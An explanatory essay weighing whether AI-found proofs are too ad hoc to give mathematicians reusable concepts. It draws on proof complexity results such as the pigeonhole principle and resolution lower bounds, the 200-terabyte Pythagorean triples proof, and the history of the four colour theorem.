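# Why AI-assisted mathematics may leave human mathematicians without abstractions to build on: the case for and against

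## What is a mathematical abstraction, and what exactly is the claim?

A theorem is a statement that someone has proved, and a proof is an argument that derives it logically from axioms (the assumptions mathematicians agree to start from) and earlier theorems. Long proofs use lemmas, lesser statements that Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* likens to the bricks of a building. Definitions name kinds of objects and their properties, such as "prime number" or "continuous function", so that people can state theorems about them and reuse those theorems.

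Until recently, people found nearly all important proofs. In 2026, AI systems began to settle major open problems, sometimes with proofs that no person can read. Some mathematicians fear that such proofs are ad hoc, meaning that their steps are of little use for proving other theorems, and that people will lack the concepts and methods they need to make later mathematics. The worry became concrete in November, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of code. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that he published no ordinary paper with the proof.

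### Proofs that a program can check

A journal article is written for other mathematicians, who can fill in small steps themselves, whereas a formal proof includes every step. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates the definition David Hilbert gave about a century ago. A formal proof is a list of statements A₁, …, Aₙ, ending with the theorem, in which every Aᵢ is either an axiom or follows from two earlier entries, some statement Aⱼ and the implication Aⱼ ⇒ Aᵢ. For example, if line 5 is "n is even" and line 9 is "if n is even, then n² is even", then line 10 can be "n² is even". Checking such a list requires no insight, so a computer can do it. The definition doesn't limit the length of the list or require that a reader learn anything from it.

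A proof assistant is software that checks formal proofs. Most of the recent AI results use Lean, which is also an open-source programming language. The project began in 2013, according to an introduction from New Mexico State University. Lean's users maintain a shared library, Mathlib, in which people have written definitions and theorems from many parts of mathematics and made them work together. As the library grows, formal proofs of new results become quicker to write, which Asterisk's *Automating Math* gives as one reason for Lean's spread among mathematicians.

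### What a new concept does

*On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* (Asvin G., 2025) uses an old puzzle to explain what concepts are for. Two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and the question is whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two adjacent squares, can exactly cover the 62 squares that remain. Each failed attempt rules out that arrangement and almost nothing else. But diagonally opposite corners have the same colour, so the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. A domino always covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each, and no tiling exists. Colour plays no part in the rules for placing dominoes, but once someone thought to consider it, a single count could replace checking every arrangement.

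His other example is the bridges of Königsberg. In the eighteenth century, seven bridges joined the city's four landmasses, and people wondered whether a walk could cross every bridge exactly once. Leonhard Euler counted the bridges at each landmass instead of tracing routes. A walker uses two bridges each time they pass through a landmass, one to arrive and one to leave. Any landmass where the walk neither starts nor ends must therefore have an even number of bridges, so at most two landmasses can have an odd number. Königsberg's landmasses had 5, 3, 3 and 3 bridges, which are all odd numbers, so no such walk exists. Mathematicians now call the network a graph, the landmasses its vertices, and the number of bridges at a vertex its degree.

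Euler's question can also be answered by checking cases. Any walk that crosses each of the seven bridges once must cross them in one of 5,040 orders, so someone could list every order and show that it fails. This would be a case-based proof, which reduces a problem to a finite list of cases and checks each one. It would be correct, but it would not apply to a town with eight bridges, whereas counting odd vertices settles the question for every connected network. An abstraction, in the sense that matters for the worry about AI, is a named concept, definition or general method that makes a whole family of problems easier in this way.

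### Implicit and explicit concepts

Asvin G. defines a concept as anything that reshapes a search. A ten-step proof with a hundred possible choices at each step has 100¹⁰ possible paths, far too many to try. An implicit concept changes which of the available moves the searcher tries first. A chess player's feeling that a position looks dangerous is an implicit concept, and so are the probabilities that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, assigned to legal moves. An explicit concept adds new moves. In the Königsberg bridge problem, skill at tracing routes would not have led anyone to "count the landmasses with an odd number of bridges", because that move does not exist in the language of routes. Explicit concepts become habitual with use, so a student of graph theory today uses the degree of a vertex without thinking about it.

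Only explicit concepts are easy to share. Once Euler had published his analysis, anyone could apply it and combine it with their own ideas, but other people can't easily do that with a pattern in a network's weights or in one person's intuition. A machine could therefore have excellent concepts, in Asvin G.'s sense, without people gaining any of them. His essay first appeared in 2025, and the results of 2026 have made its remarks on what AI systems cannot yet do, such as proving deep theorems, out of date. Its account of concepts does not depend on those remarks.

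He also proposes five tests of a good concept, without claiming that the list is complete. Information density is how much a single step in the new vocabulary accomplishes, as when one count of colours replaces an enormous number of attempted tilings. Breadth is how large a family of problems the concept helps with; he considers a concept that helps with only one problem closer to a trick. Decomposability is whether the concept breaks a hard problem into parts that one can check separately. His example is germ theory. Before it, a doctor knew only that the patient had not improved, but afterwards the doctor could ask whether a particular bacterium was present and whether a given drug killed it.

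Generativity and transfer describe how a concept remains useful after the original problem is solved. A generative concept lets people ask questions that they could not have stated in the old language. With the concept of a graph, for example, one can draw a connected graph on a sphere and ask how the numbers of vertices, edges and faces are related. The answer is always V − E + F = 2 (for a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2). A concept transfers when it reveals common structure in fields that looked unrelated. If a graph cuts a surface with g holes into disc-like pieces, V − E + F equals 2 − 2g, so counting vertices, edges and faces became a way to distinguish surfaces with different numbers of holes.

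In the two worked examples, degree is a better abstraction than colouring. Colouring proves many tilings impossible, but equal numbers of each colour do not guarantee a tiling. If we remove both neighbours of a corner square and two squares of the corner's colour elsewhere, 30 squares of each colour remain, but no domino can cover the corner. Degree gives a complete answer for connected networks, and it also opened a whole subject. So concepts can be better or worse, and proofs can be more or less ad hoc.

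### How much definitions save

Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, tried to measure what definitions do for mathematics as a whole. They start with the ordinary way of writing numbers. In tally marks, 999,999 takes 999,999 strokes. If ten, a hundred and so on up to a hundred thousand have names, it takes 54 symbols, nine of each size. A number with d digits in base b needs at most (b − 1)d symbols, so a few names give an exponential saving. They also proved a limit for strings of symbols in which order matters and no two different strings count as equal. If the number of names grows only polynomially with string length, the names shorten the worst strings by at most a constant factor, because most such strings have no structure that a definition could use.

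To see which picture fits real mathematics, they took the October 2025 version of Mathlib, which has roughly 500,000 entries, and computed how long each entry would be if every defined term were replaced by its definition until only primitive terms remained. The median length of the entries as written is between 50 and 120 tokens, whether they rest on a few layers of earlier definitions or on nearly 300. The expanded length, however, roughly doubles with every layer, and the longest expansion, of a result in algebraic geometry, has about 10¹⁰⁴ primitive terms. That figure counts a lemma again each time a proof relies on it, so it measures how long the entry would be if neither definitions nor lemmas could be named and reused.

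Aksenov and colleagues conclude that human mathematics is the small part of all valid deduction in which nested definitions compress well. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) gives a typical example of what lies outside that part: a proof that some long, patternless logical formula has or lacks a solution. Such proofs do not compress, and they are not typical of what people can understand or care about. A computer need not stay in the compressible part. Mathlib is weak evidence for how much deduction lies outside that part, since people chose what went into it and wrote it to be usable, as Aksenov and colleagues partly concede.

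Compression is also an imperfect sign of a good idea. One Mathlib entry of seven tokens unfolds to 10⁴⁸ terms merely because it abbreviates something deep. Asvin G. argues that a concept matters for its capacity to open new questions, and such abbreviations support his view. Nobody knows how to measure that capacity, which is one reason the dispute about AI proofs so often depends on expert judgement.

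### What one can take from a theorem

A later mathematician can reuse a theorem's statement, its method or its definitions. In the Königsberg bridge problem, the statement that no walk crosses all seven bridges exactly once applies only to that city. The method, pairing each arrival with a departure, works for any network. The definitions of graph, vertex and degree turned out to be more useful than either. For other theorems, the statement alone can be enough. Many results in number theory begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and a proof of the hypothesis would make them unconditional even for mathematicians who didn't understand the proof. Relying on a statement without understanding its proof is called black-box use, and a formal proof allows it even if the proof is unreadable. The worry about AI concerns the method and the definitions.

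*The fall of the theorem economy*, which Bessis published in April 2026, gives an example from his own career of how much can depend on definitions. He counts among his best results a theorem in an unsubmitted preprint on Garside categories, a topic in algebra. The hard part was sensing that something like it should hold and finding a framework that made it easy to state. The proof took only a few pages of ordinary group theory. One of the preprint's definitions then became the key ingredient in his solution of a classical problem in his field, the K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups, and the new language was used in a 700-page book. He thinks the definitions were better mathematics than the solution of the conjecture, although the solution made his reputation.

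Bessis also quotes the Fields medalist Peter Scholze: "What I care most about are definitions." Scholze adds that mathematicians do not find the right ones by pure thought, and have to look for problems where progress requires a new key concept. If he is right, mathematicians get their concepts from working on hard problems, and a machine that solves those problems first may deprive them of the concepts as well as the credit.

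### The claim in four steps

Put in full, the claim that AI will leave mathematicians without abstractions to build on is a chain of four steps:

1. Proofs found by AI systems tend to be ad hoc.
2. People do not turn these proofs into theory afterwards.
3. AI systems do not supply theory that people can use, either.
4. People stop building theory on their own.

Asvin G. gives a reason to expect ad hoc proofs. People have poor working memories and calculate slowly, so they develop concepts that keep the remaining search short. A system with vastly more computing power can carry out the long search, so it has less need for such concepts. Bessis cites an early observation by the mathematician Daniel Litt that fits this argument. After AI systems attempted the ten research problems of the First Proof project in February 2026, Litt found that human authors often developed useful new objects and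 terminology along the way, while the models "usually just plow ahead". This evidence comes from only ten problems, and the models of that February were much weaker than those that followed.

Ad hoc proofs would do little harm if people then reworked them. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) calls the last stage of such work canonicalization. Mathematicians restate a result in its natural generality, replace its first proof with the right one, and absorb the result into the standard theory. Tao considers this stage the slowest and most valuable, and he expects AI proofs to pile up faster than people can digest them. Bessis adds that once a company has taken the credit for a result, whoever reworks the proof gets little reward.

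AI systems might do the reworking themselves, or invent the theory in the first place. The evidence that they do not is mostly reports that they have not done so yet, which is weak support for a claim about the future. In August 2026, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* held that no AI had yet developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem. In September, Klainerman (2026) wrote in *AI will not make mathematicians obsolete* that the most striking AI results had each produced a particular example, through a search guided by ideas that people had developed. Both articles predate the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

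Of the four possibilities, people giving up theory altogether sounds the least likely, but there is an argument for it. Mathematicians have given jobs and prizes to those who prove hard theorems. Bessis argues that this worked because solving a big conjecture was a reliable sign that someone had come up with a new concept. Tao makes a similar point with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Solving problems used to advance the other aims of mathematics too, such as developing new techniques and training students, so it was a good measure of progress on them. If machines solve problems without advancing those aims, a profession that keeps rewarding solutions will no longer give anyone an incentive to build theory.

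The claim needs all four steps because each rules out a different source of abstractions: the proofs themselves, people's later work on them, theory from the machines, and theory that people build for their own reasons. If even one source remains, mathematicians still have something to build on, and the claim weakens to saying that they will have less of it or get it later. If each step had a 70 per cent chance of being true and the four were independent, the whole claim would have about a 24 per cent chance. The steps are not independent, though. A lack of reward would discourage people both from digesting machine proofs and from building new theory, so the chance that all four steps hold is higher than this calculation gives. An AI that explained mathematics well would undermine two steps at once, since people could use its explanations both as theory and as help in reworking other proofs.

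The concern is about understanding rather than correctness. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib declared "full confidence" in Alpöge's proof, and also reports the complaint that people cannot read it. Both can be true. Asvin G. had imagined nearly the same case, a certified 10,000-page Lean proof of the same theorem with no reusable idea in it. He wrote that such a proof is entirely sufficient if the purpose of mathematics is to establish which statements are true, but that something essential is missing if the purpose is to build understanding. Litt told Quanta Magazine that he mostly wants to "understand what's true and why it's true", and that he would happily learn a proof from a language model that could explain it.

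Philosophers disagree about what understanding is. A June 2026 article in Boston Review lists recent proposals, no two of which agree. One is that understanding a proof means being able to reconstruct the plan behind it, and another is that understanding means having whatever abilities let one reason successfully. We can assess the claim about AI without settling this dispute. For any machine-found proof, we can ask whether the people who have studied it can now solve problems that they could not solve before and could not have solved by citing the theorem alone.

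## Can deep theorems be proved by checking cases, without new concepts?

The first step in the argument is that AI systems tend to find ad hoc proofs. Whether they could keep doing so on the hardest problems depends partly on whether those problems have proofs of manageable length that avoid lemmas and new definitions. Proof complexity, the study of how long proofs must be, has exact answers for several systems of rules.

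Checking cases can prove a theorem only if a finite list of cases is enough. By 2004, computers had confirmed that the first ten trillion nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function satisfy the Riemann hypothesis, but this proved nothing about the infinitely many others. For the four colour theorem, people first had to find an argument that reduced the problem to a finite list for a computer to check. A finite list can still be too long to check, even when the fact to be proved is obvious.

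### Eleven pigeons in ten holes

By the pigeonhole principle, if 11 pigeons sit in 10 holes, some hole contains at least two of them. Counting proves this in one line, because ten holes with at most one pigeon each hold at most ten pigeons. Someone who could not count would have to check every placement. Each of the 11 pigeons has 10 possible holes, so there are 10¹¹ placements. A computer that checks a billion per second would finish in 100 seconds. For 51 pigeons and 50 holes, the counting proof is still one line, but there are about 4 × 10⁸⁶ placements to check, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

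A SAT solver is a program that decides whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to a set of variables satisfies a logical formula. For the pigeon problem, the variable p(i, j) is true when pigeon i is in hole j. The formula is a list of clauses, each a set of alternatives of which at least one must hold. Eleven clauses, one for each pigeon, require that pigeon to be in at least one of the 10 holes. Another 550, one for each hole and each pair of pigeons, require at least one of the two pigeons to be outside that hole. The principle holds for these numbers if no assignment satisfies all 561 clauses.

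Most solvers in effect use a single rule, called resolution. It derives "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x", since A must hold if x is false and B must hold if x is true. A proof that the clauses are contradictory ends with the empty clause, which has no alternatives and so can never hold. With two pigeons and one hole, the clauses are "p₁", "p₂" and "not p₁ or not p₂". Resolving the first with the last gives "not p₂", and resolving that with "p₂" gives the empty clause.

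Resolution needs far fewer steps than listing placements, because the clauses it derives can serve as lemmas. In the example with 11 pigeons, for any i from 1 to 11 and any set of 11 − i holes, resolution can derive the clause that at least one of the first i pigeons is in that set. When i is 1, the set is all ten holes and the clause is one of the original ones. When i is 2, there are ten such clauses, one for each set of nine holes, and they hold because two pigeons can't share the single hole left out. When i is 11, the set is empty, so the clause is the contradiction. There is one clause for each set of holes, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 in all, plus the steps between them. For n holes, *P ≠ NP, propositional proof complexity, and resolution lower bounds* gives the length of the obvious resolution proofs as 2ⁿ times a polynomial in n.

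This number still doubles with every extra hole, and for 100 holes it is about 10³⁰. A person would replace the ten clauses for i = 2 with the single statement that any nine holes contain one of the first two pigeons. Resolution cannot express "any nine holes", so the proof must treat each set of nine separately.

Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that even a cleverer resolution proof cannot avoid this. As stated in *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (2026), his theorem is that every resolution proof for n holes has size at least 2ᶜⁿ for some fixed c > 0 once n is large. Nordström (2015), in *On the Interplay Between Proof Complexity and SAT Solving*, concludes that resolution "really cannot count". However many pigeons there are, the number of steps grows faster than any polynomial in the number of holes. This matters for real programs, because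 one can in principle extract a resolution proof from the run of a typical solver. Solvers often handle industrial formulas with millions of variables, but Nordström notes that they can fail on formulas with a few hundred.

Resolution lacks the concept of parity as well as that of counting. In any graph, the degrees of the vertices add up to an even number, because every edge has two ends. Alasdair Urquhart proved in 1987 that resolution needs exponentially many steps to refute formulas that contradict this fact for certain well-connected graphs. A stronger system, resolution over parities, also allows statements about whether a sum of variables is odd or even, and it refutes those formulas easily. But counting remains about as hard in this system. Braun (2026), in *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle*, proved with substantial help from Claude and GPT models that it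 needs a nearly exponential number of steps for a version of the pigeon problem that writes hole numbers in binary.

### What a definition changes

Extended resolution adds one rule, which lets the prover introduce a new variable x at any point and define it as "a and b", where a and b are existing variables or their negations. The definition takes three clauses: "x or not a or not b", "not x or a", and "not x or b". It adds no information about the original problem, since x is only a name for "a and b".

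In 1976, Stephen Cook used this rule to give a short proof of the pigeonhole principle. Suppose that 11 pigeons sit in 10 holes with no sharing. If pigeon 11 leaves and any other pigeon in hole 10 moves to the hole that pigeon 11 left, the remaining 10 pigeons sit in the first 9 holes, still with no sharing. The proof expresses this with new variables q(i, j), where q(i, j) is true if pigeon i is in hole j, or if pigeon i is in hole 10 and pigeon 11 is in hole j. A modest number of resolution steps then shows that the new variables satisfy all the clauses of the problem for 10 pigeons and 9 holes. After nine rounds, only two pigeons and one hole remain, and two more steps give the contradiction.

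The proof needs 330 such variables for ten holes and 333,300 for a hundred. The number of steps grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of holes, so a hundred holes take about 10⁸ steps, compared with 10³⁰ for the obvious proof without definitions. Like the colours on the mutilated chessboard, the moved pigeons are not part of the original problem. The extension rule allows a prover to define them, but nothing in the rule shows that they would be useful.

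This example makes precise Asvin G.'s distinction between implicit and explicit concepts. A solver that gets better at choosing which clauses to resolve has improved its implicit concepts, but Haken's theorem limits what that can achieve, and only a richer language can get past the limit.

There are other ways to enrich the language besides definitions. *The Cook-Reckhow definition* (2019) reports that Samuel Buss found polynomial-size proofs in ordinary textbook logic, without the extension rule, by writing out the counting in large formulas. If we restrict how deeply those formulas may nest "and" and "or", the proofs become exponentially long again. So a short proof must be able to express the count, whether or not it names it. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, it was still unknown in April 2026 whether names ever shorten proofs in textbook logic by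 more than a polynomial factor. They are known to do so in resolution, which cannot write the large formulas.

### The cost of removing lemmas

Logicians call the use of a lemma a cut. A prover proves some statement C, then uses C to prove the theorem, which need not mention C. In the 1930s, Gerhard Gentzen showed how to turn any proof in first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists", into one with no cuts. First-order proofs can therefore do without lemmas in principle, but they can be far longer as a result.

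Suppose a property P holds for 0, and whenever it holds for a number, it also holds for the next one. Proving that P holds for 65,536 one number at a time takes 65,536 steps. Let "jump k" be the lemma that if P holds for any number y, it also holds for y + 2ᵏ. We assumed jump 0, and using jump k twice proves jump k + 1. Since 65,536 is 2¹⁶, the sixteen lemmas from jump 1 to jump 16 are enough to prove that P holds for it.

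The same trick works one level up. We call k good if jump k is true. Then 0 is good, and whenever k is good, so is k + 1. Goodness therefore has the two features we assumed of P, so another short series of lemmas proves that 65,536 is good. This means P holds for 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, a number with 19,729 digits, which no computer could reach one step at a time. Each further level adds another exponent to the tower.

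In 1979, Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently proved that lemmas can shorten proofs by this much. They found sequences of theorems whose proofs with lemmas grow slowly, while their shortest proofs without lemmas grow like the sequence 2, 4, 16, 65,536, 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, in which each number is 2 raised to the power of the one before. Orevkov's theorems work much like the example of the jumps. Logicians built these theorems to make the gap as large as possible, so we can't infer from them how long a typical theorem's proof would be without lemmas.

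The pigeonhole principle is a milder but more natural case. *Cirquent calculus deepened* (2007) notes that the principle has no polynomial-size proofs in the usual cut-free systems, and that all the short proofs then known used cuts, definitions or a substitution rule. The paper adds a short proof in a system where formulas can share parts, which is another way to write something once and use it many times.

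### The 200-terabyte proof

A 2016 proof shows how far case checking can go. Ronald Graham had offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether the positive whole numbers can be split into two parts so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple (three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5). Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* that they cannot. The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be split this way, but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot, and any split of all the positive whole numbers would also split those 7,825.

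There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to divide them, a number with 2,356 digits, so the solver could not try them one at a time. In 2017, *The Science of Brute Force* explained the method with a smaller problem, which is to colour the numbers from 1 to 9 red or blue so that no three different numbers with a + b = c have the same colour. If 1 and 3 are blue, then 2 and 4 must be red, because 1 + 2 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4, so 6 must be blue, which makes 7 and 9 red. But 2 + 7 = 9, so 2, 7 and 9 cannot all be red. This rules out all 128 colourings in which 1 and 3 are blue, and with a good choice of which number to colour next, six such cases rule out all 512 possible colourings.

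For the Pythagorean problem, the solver divided the search into a million cases and then divided those again into billions. The work took two days on 800 processor cores. Heule and colleagues had cut the estimated computing time from 300,000 hours to 35,000 by adjusting, by hand, the constants in the rule for choosing where to divide. The complete proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. For *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016), a second team generated the proof again and ran it through a formally verified checker, which confirmed that the million cases cover every possibility and that each one is impossible.

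Heule and colleagues partly explained why no allowed division reaches 7,825. In every allowed division of the numbers up to 7,824, the same 2,304 numbers always fall in the same parts, apart from swapping the two parts. Among them, 5,180 and 5,865 are always together in one part, and 625 and 7,800 in the other. Each pair forms a Pythagorean triple with 7,825, so 7,825 cannot go in either part. But the only explanation for why those four numbers have fixed places is the computation. *how hard really is sat* (2016) lists all seven Pythagorean triples that contain 7,825, finds nothing in them that makes the number special, and suggests thinking of it as a tipping point.

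This proof is ad hoc by any ordinary standard. It does not help with the same question for three parts, where a division exists up to at least ten million and the answer may never be known. A useful comparison is the Erdős discrepancy problem, which asks whether, for every infinite sequence of +1s and −1s and every bound C, the terms at some evenly spaced positions d, 2d, 3d, …, kd have a sum greater than C in absolute value. A solver settled the case C = 2 by showing that 1,161 terms are always enough to exceed that bound. Tao later proved the statement for every C, using ideas that a longer list of cases would not have supplied.

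Heule and colleagues themselves call solver proofs "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view. In *Everything's Bigger in Texas*, Heule writes that a shorter proof would have been preferable, though he and his colleagues do not know whether one exists. *The Science of Brute Force* calls a short statement "alien" if it has only very long proofs. It considers the exact threshold of 7,825 a likely example, even if someone eventually finds a short proof that some threshold must exist. The solver's proof format would have allowed new definitions, since in theory it is as powerful as extended resolution, but the solver had no good way to find useful ones. The article suggests looking for recurring patterns in such a proof and naming them, and notes that hardly anyone had tried this.

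### Theorems that no definition can help with

It is unclear how much of mathematics is like the Pythagorean proof. Mathlib compresses as ordinary numbers do, not as arbitrary strings do. From this, Aksenov and colleagues infer that the number of humanly interesting statements grows only polynomially with length, while the number of provable statements grows exponentially. This inference depends on a toy model, so the growth rates are less certain than the measurements on Mathlib. For example, if there were r³ interesting statements of length r and 2ʳ provable ones, then at length 100 there would be a million interesting statements and about 10³⁰ provable ones.

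When Aksenov and colleagues counted only definition-like entries in their data as names, such as those that introduce a new kind of object or property, the names gave little compression. This fits well with the theorems of Statman and Orevkov. The test is crude, but it suggests that much of the compression in mathematics comes from reusing lemmas. Definitions may contribute more by making those lemmas possible to state than by shortening proofs directly.

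The evidence about the region outside human mathematics is part proof and part conjecture. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that typical random contradictory formulas need exponentially long resolution proofs. Aksenov and colleagues argue, from standard assumptions in complexity theory, that stronger proof systems can't avoid this either, so that one must essentially check every assignment of truth values. Pavel Pudlák proved a limit without such assumptions for a different family, the statements that a given formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols. If the system is consistent and reasonably strong, its own shortest proof of such a statement has at least about √k symbols, whatever definitions anyone adds. If k is 10¹⁰⁰, that is around 10⁵⁰ symbols. A new axiom stating that the system is consistent would make the proof short.

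If a theorem has no short proof, an AI that proves it by brute force has not deprived mathematicians of a concept, because there was none to find. The loss is possible only for theorems that also have a conceptual proof, and we cannot tell from a long proof whether a shorter one exists. Nobody knows whether the Boolean Pythagorean triples theorem, proved by computer in 2016, has a conceptual proof.

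### How much computing power can replace

*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* gives a rough formula for the time a prover needs to find a proof. If the shortest proof has length m and the prover must consider about b serious options at each step, the search takes around bᵐ time, up to a constant factor in the exponent. The length of proof a prover can find therefore grows only with the logarithm of its computing power. A thousand times more computing power adds about 10 steps if b is 2, and about 72 if better judgement has reduced b to 1.1.

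Lemmas change this calculation much more. A direct search for a 20-step proof with ten options at each step has 10²⁰ possible paths. If the halfway statement is already known, the prover can instead search for two ten-step proofs, with 10¹⁰ paths each, and finish five billion times faster. But each lemma or definition in the prover's library also adds an option at every step, so badly chosen ones slow the search down. Finding good ones requires a search too, and the computation required also grows exponentially with the size of the idea.

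A machine with great computing power can do without some concepts that people would need, but not without concepts altogether. In their essay, Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman expect that even AI systems a billion times faster than people will have to keep to the parts of mathematics where definitions and lemmas shorten proofs. They also guess that a proof of middling length for an AI may be a million times longer than one for a person. Many theorems could have proofs in that range, short enough for a machine to find using existing concepts but too long for a person to find without new ones. For those theorems, the first step of the claim could be true for a long time.

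### Lemmas made for whom?

Even when a machine must form lemmas, people may not be able to use them. Every clause a SAT solver learns is a lemma in the strict sense, since the solver derives it once and then reuses it. The Pythagorean proof contains a vast number of these clauses, but they have not given mathematicians a theory of Pythagorean triples.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* argues that different reasoners will find different abstractions useful. The libraries of proof assistants already contain many definitions and proofs that the software needs but people find trivial. Conversely, a far more capable AI might need only a two-page account of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that almost no human reader could follow.

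According to the essay, compressible mathematics should be the easiest to explain as well as the most fruitful. This is partly right, because a lemma that shortens many proofs has breadth, one of Asvin G.'s marks of a good concept. But people also need each lemma to be short enough to hold in mind. Mathlib's entries stay short however many layers they rest on, probably partly because human memory is limited. A machine that can work with statements of a million tokens has no such reason to keep them short. It could build a library with fewer layers and much longer lemmas, which might compress mathematics just as well but be unreadable to people.

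## How did mathematicians judge the first large computer proofs?

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any map on which countries sharing a border must have different colours. They designed the argument themselves and used a computer for part of the checking, so the proof was computer-assisted rather than found by a machine. But nobody could repeat the computation by hand, and this was the first proof of a famous theorem that no one could read in full. Mathematicians have now had fifty years to build on it.

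### Kempe's swaps

Francis Guthrie posed the four-colour problem in 1852. Mathematicians turn a map into a graph by putting a vertex in each country and joining two vertices when their countries share a border. They then add edges until every face is a triangle. Extra edges only make colouring harder, so it is enough to prove the theorem for these triangulated graphs.

If the four colour theorem is false, there is a counterexample with the fewest possible vertices, and four colours are enough for every smaller planar graph. If some vertex in this counterexample has three neighbours, we can remove it, colour the rest, and put it back with a colour that none of its neighbours has. This can fail with four neighbours, because they may be red, blue, green and yellow in order around the vertex.

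In 1879, Alfred Kempe, a barrister, found a way to free a colour for the vertex in the middle. He started at the red neighbour and followed every path that uses only red and green vertices. If these paths never reach the green neighbour, swapping red and green along all of them turns the red neighbour green and frees red for the middle vertex. If they reach the green neighbour, they complete a loop that separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. No path of blue and yellow vertices can then connect those two, so swapping blue and yellow on the blue neighbour's side frees blue instead.

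Kempe thought he could handle five neighbours as well, by making two swaps. Mathematicians accepted his proof for eleven years, until Percy Heawood noticed in 1890 that the first swap can reroute the paths on which the second depends. Heawood saved enough of the argument to prove that five colours always suffice. Kempe's failed proof also supplied key ideas for the eventual one (Quanta Magazine, 2023).

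### A list that no map can avoid

Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, shows why vertices with five neighbours matter. In a triangulated graph, every face has three edges and every edge borders two faces, so 3F = 2E. Substituting this into Euler's formula gives E = 3V − 6. The degrees add up to twice the number of edges, or 6V − 12, so if each vertex has a charge of 6 minus its degree, the charges add up to 12. Some vertex must therefore have a positive charge, which means it has five neighbours or fewer. Kempe's swaps show that a smallest counterexample has no vertices with four or fewer neighbours, so it must have vertices with exactly five.

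Since nobody could rule out a single vertex of degree 5, later mathematicians looked at configurations, which are larger pieces of the graph around such vertices. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every smallest counterexample must contain at least one of them. A configuration is reducible if no smallest counterexample can contain it. If every configuration in an unavoidable set is reducible, there is no counterexample.

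The usual way to show that a set is unavoidable is discharging, which moves charge between neighbouring vertices by fixed rules. A 1904 theorem by Paul Wernicke is a small example. If every vertex has degree at least 5, then some vertex of degree 5 is next to one of degree 5 or 6. Suppose this never happens, and let each vertex of degree 5 give a fifth of a unit to each of its neighbours. It starts with 1 and receives nothing, because none of its neighbours has degree 5, so it ends with 0. A vertex of degree 6 starts with 0 and also receives nothing. A vertex of degree 7 starts with −1. Its neighbours form a ring in which no two consecutive vertices have degree 5, so at most three of them give it charge, and it ends with at most −2/5. Vertices of higher degree end up lower still. No vertex ends with a positive charge, but the total must still be 12, which is a contradiction.

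Wernicke's two pairs are unavoidable, but Kempe's swaps are not enough to prove them reducible. The smallest useful configuration is a diamond of four vertices of degree 5, which George Birkhoff proved reducible in 1913. Appel and Haken had to refine the discharging rules until every vertex that kept a positive charge was near a configuration they could reduce.

To test whether a configuration is reducible, a computer checks the colourings of the ring of vertices around it. If a smallest counterexample contained the configuration, we could delete the configuration and colour what remains, including the ring. The computer lists every colouring of the ring and marks those that extend to the configuration. It then marks each colouring that one of Kempe's swaps is certain to turn into a marked one, whatever the rest of the graph looks like, and repeats this until it finds no more. If every colouring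 is marked, the configuration is reducible. For some configurations, Appel and Haken replaced the deleted part with something smaller before colouring the rest. If colourings that differ only in the names of the colours are counted once, a ring of 6 vertices has 31 colourings and a ring of 14, the largest size they used, has 199,291.

Appel and Haken's published proof of the four color theorem used 1,482 configurations, according to *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026). A reader faced 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 more pages with almost 2,500 diagrams, 400 pages on microfiche and about 1,200 hours of computing. Appel and Haken gave these figures in 1986, and *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes them. Anyone can learn the method in an afternoon, and all of its main ideas are older than the proof,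 but nobody can take in the whole list of configurations.

### Was the proof correct?

Scientific American's *The Solution of the Four-Color-Map Problem* presented the result to general readers as "a new kind of proof". According to Yu and Jia's *Truth Without Comprehension* (2025), mathematicians worried that the program might contain hidden errors and that a truth that nobody could see might not mean much.

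The first worry was reasonable. Oscar Lanford, who had proved a theorem with a computer's help, held that one had to understand how the machine rounded numbers and how its operating system shared out time, as well as prove the program correct. Rounding does not matter for the four colour theorem, which involves only whole numbers, but a programming error would. The human part of the proof caused at least as much trouble. Appel and Haken had done the discharging by hand, and in 1981 a student named Ulrich Schmidt, who had checked about 40 per cent of it, found an error that they had to repair.

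In *An update on the Four-Color Theorem*, Thomas explains that he and his colleagues tried to verify the original proof, soon gave up, and decided it would be more worthwhile to make their own. Their proof, *The Four-Colour Theorem* (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 1997), still needed a computer but reduced the list to 633 configurations and cut the discharging rules from more than 300 to 32. They also wrote out the discharging part in a form that a computer could check.

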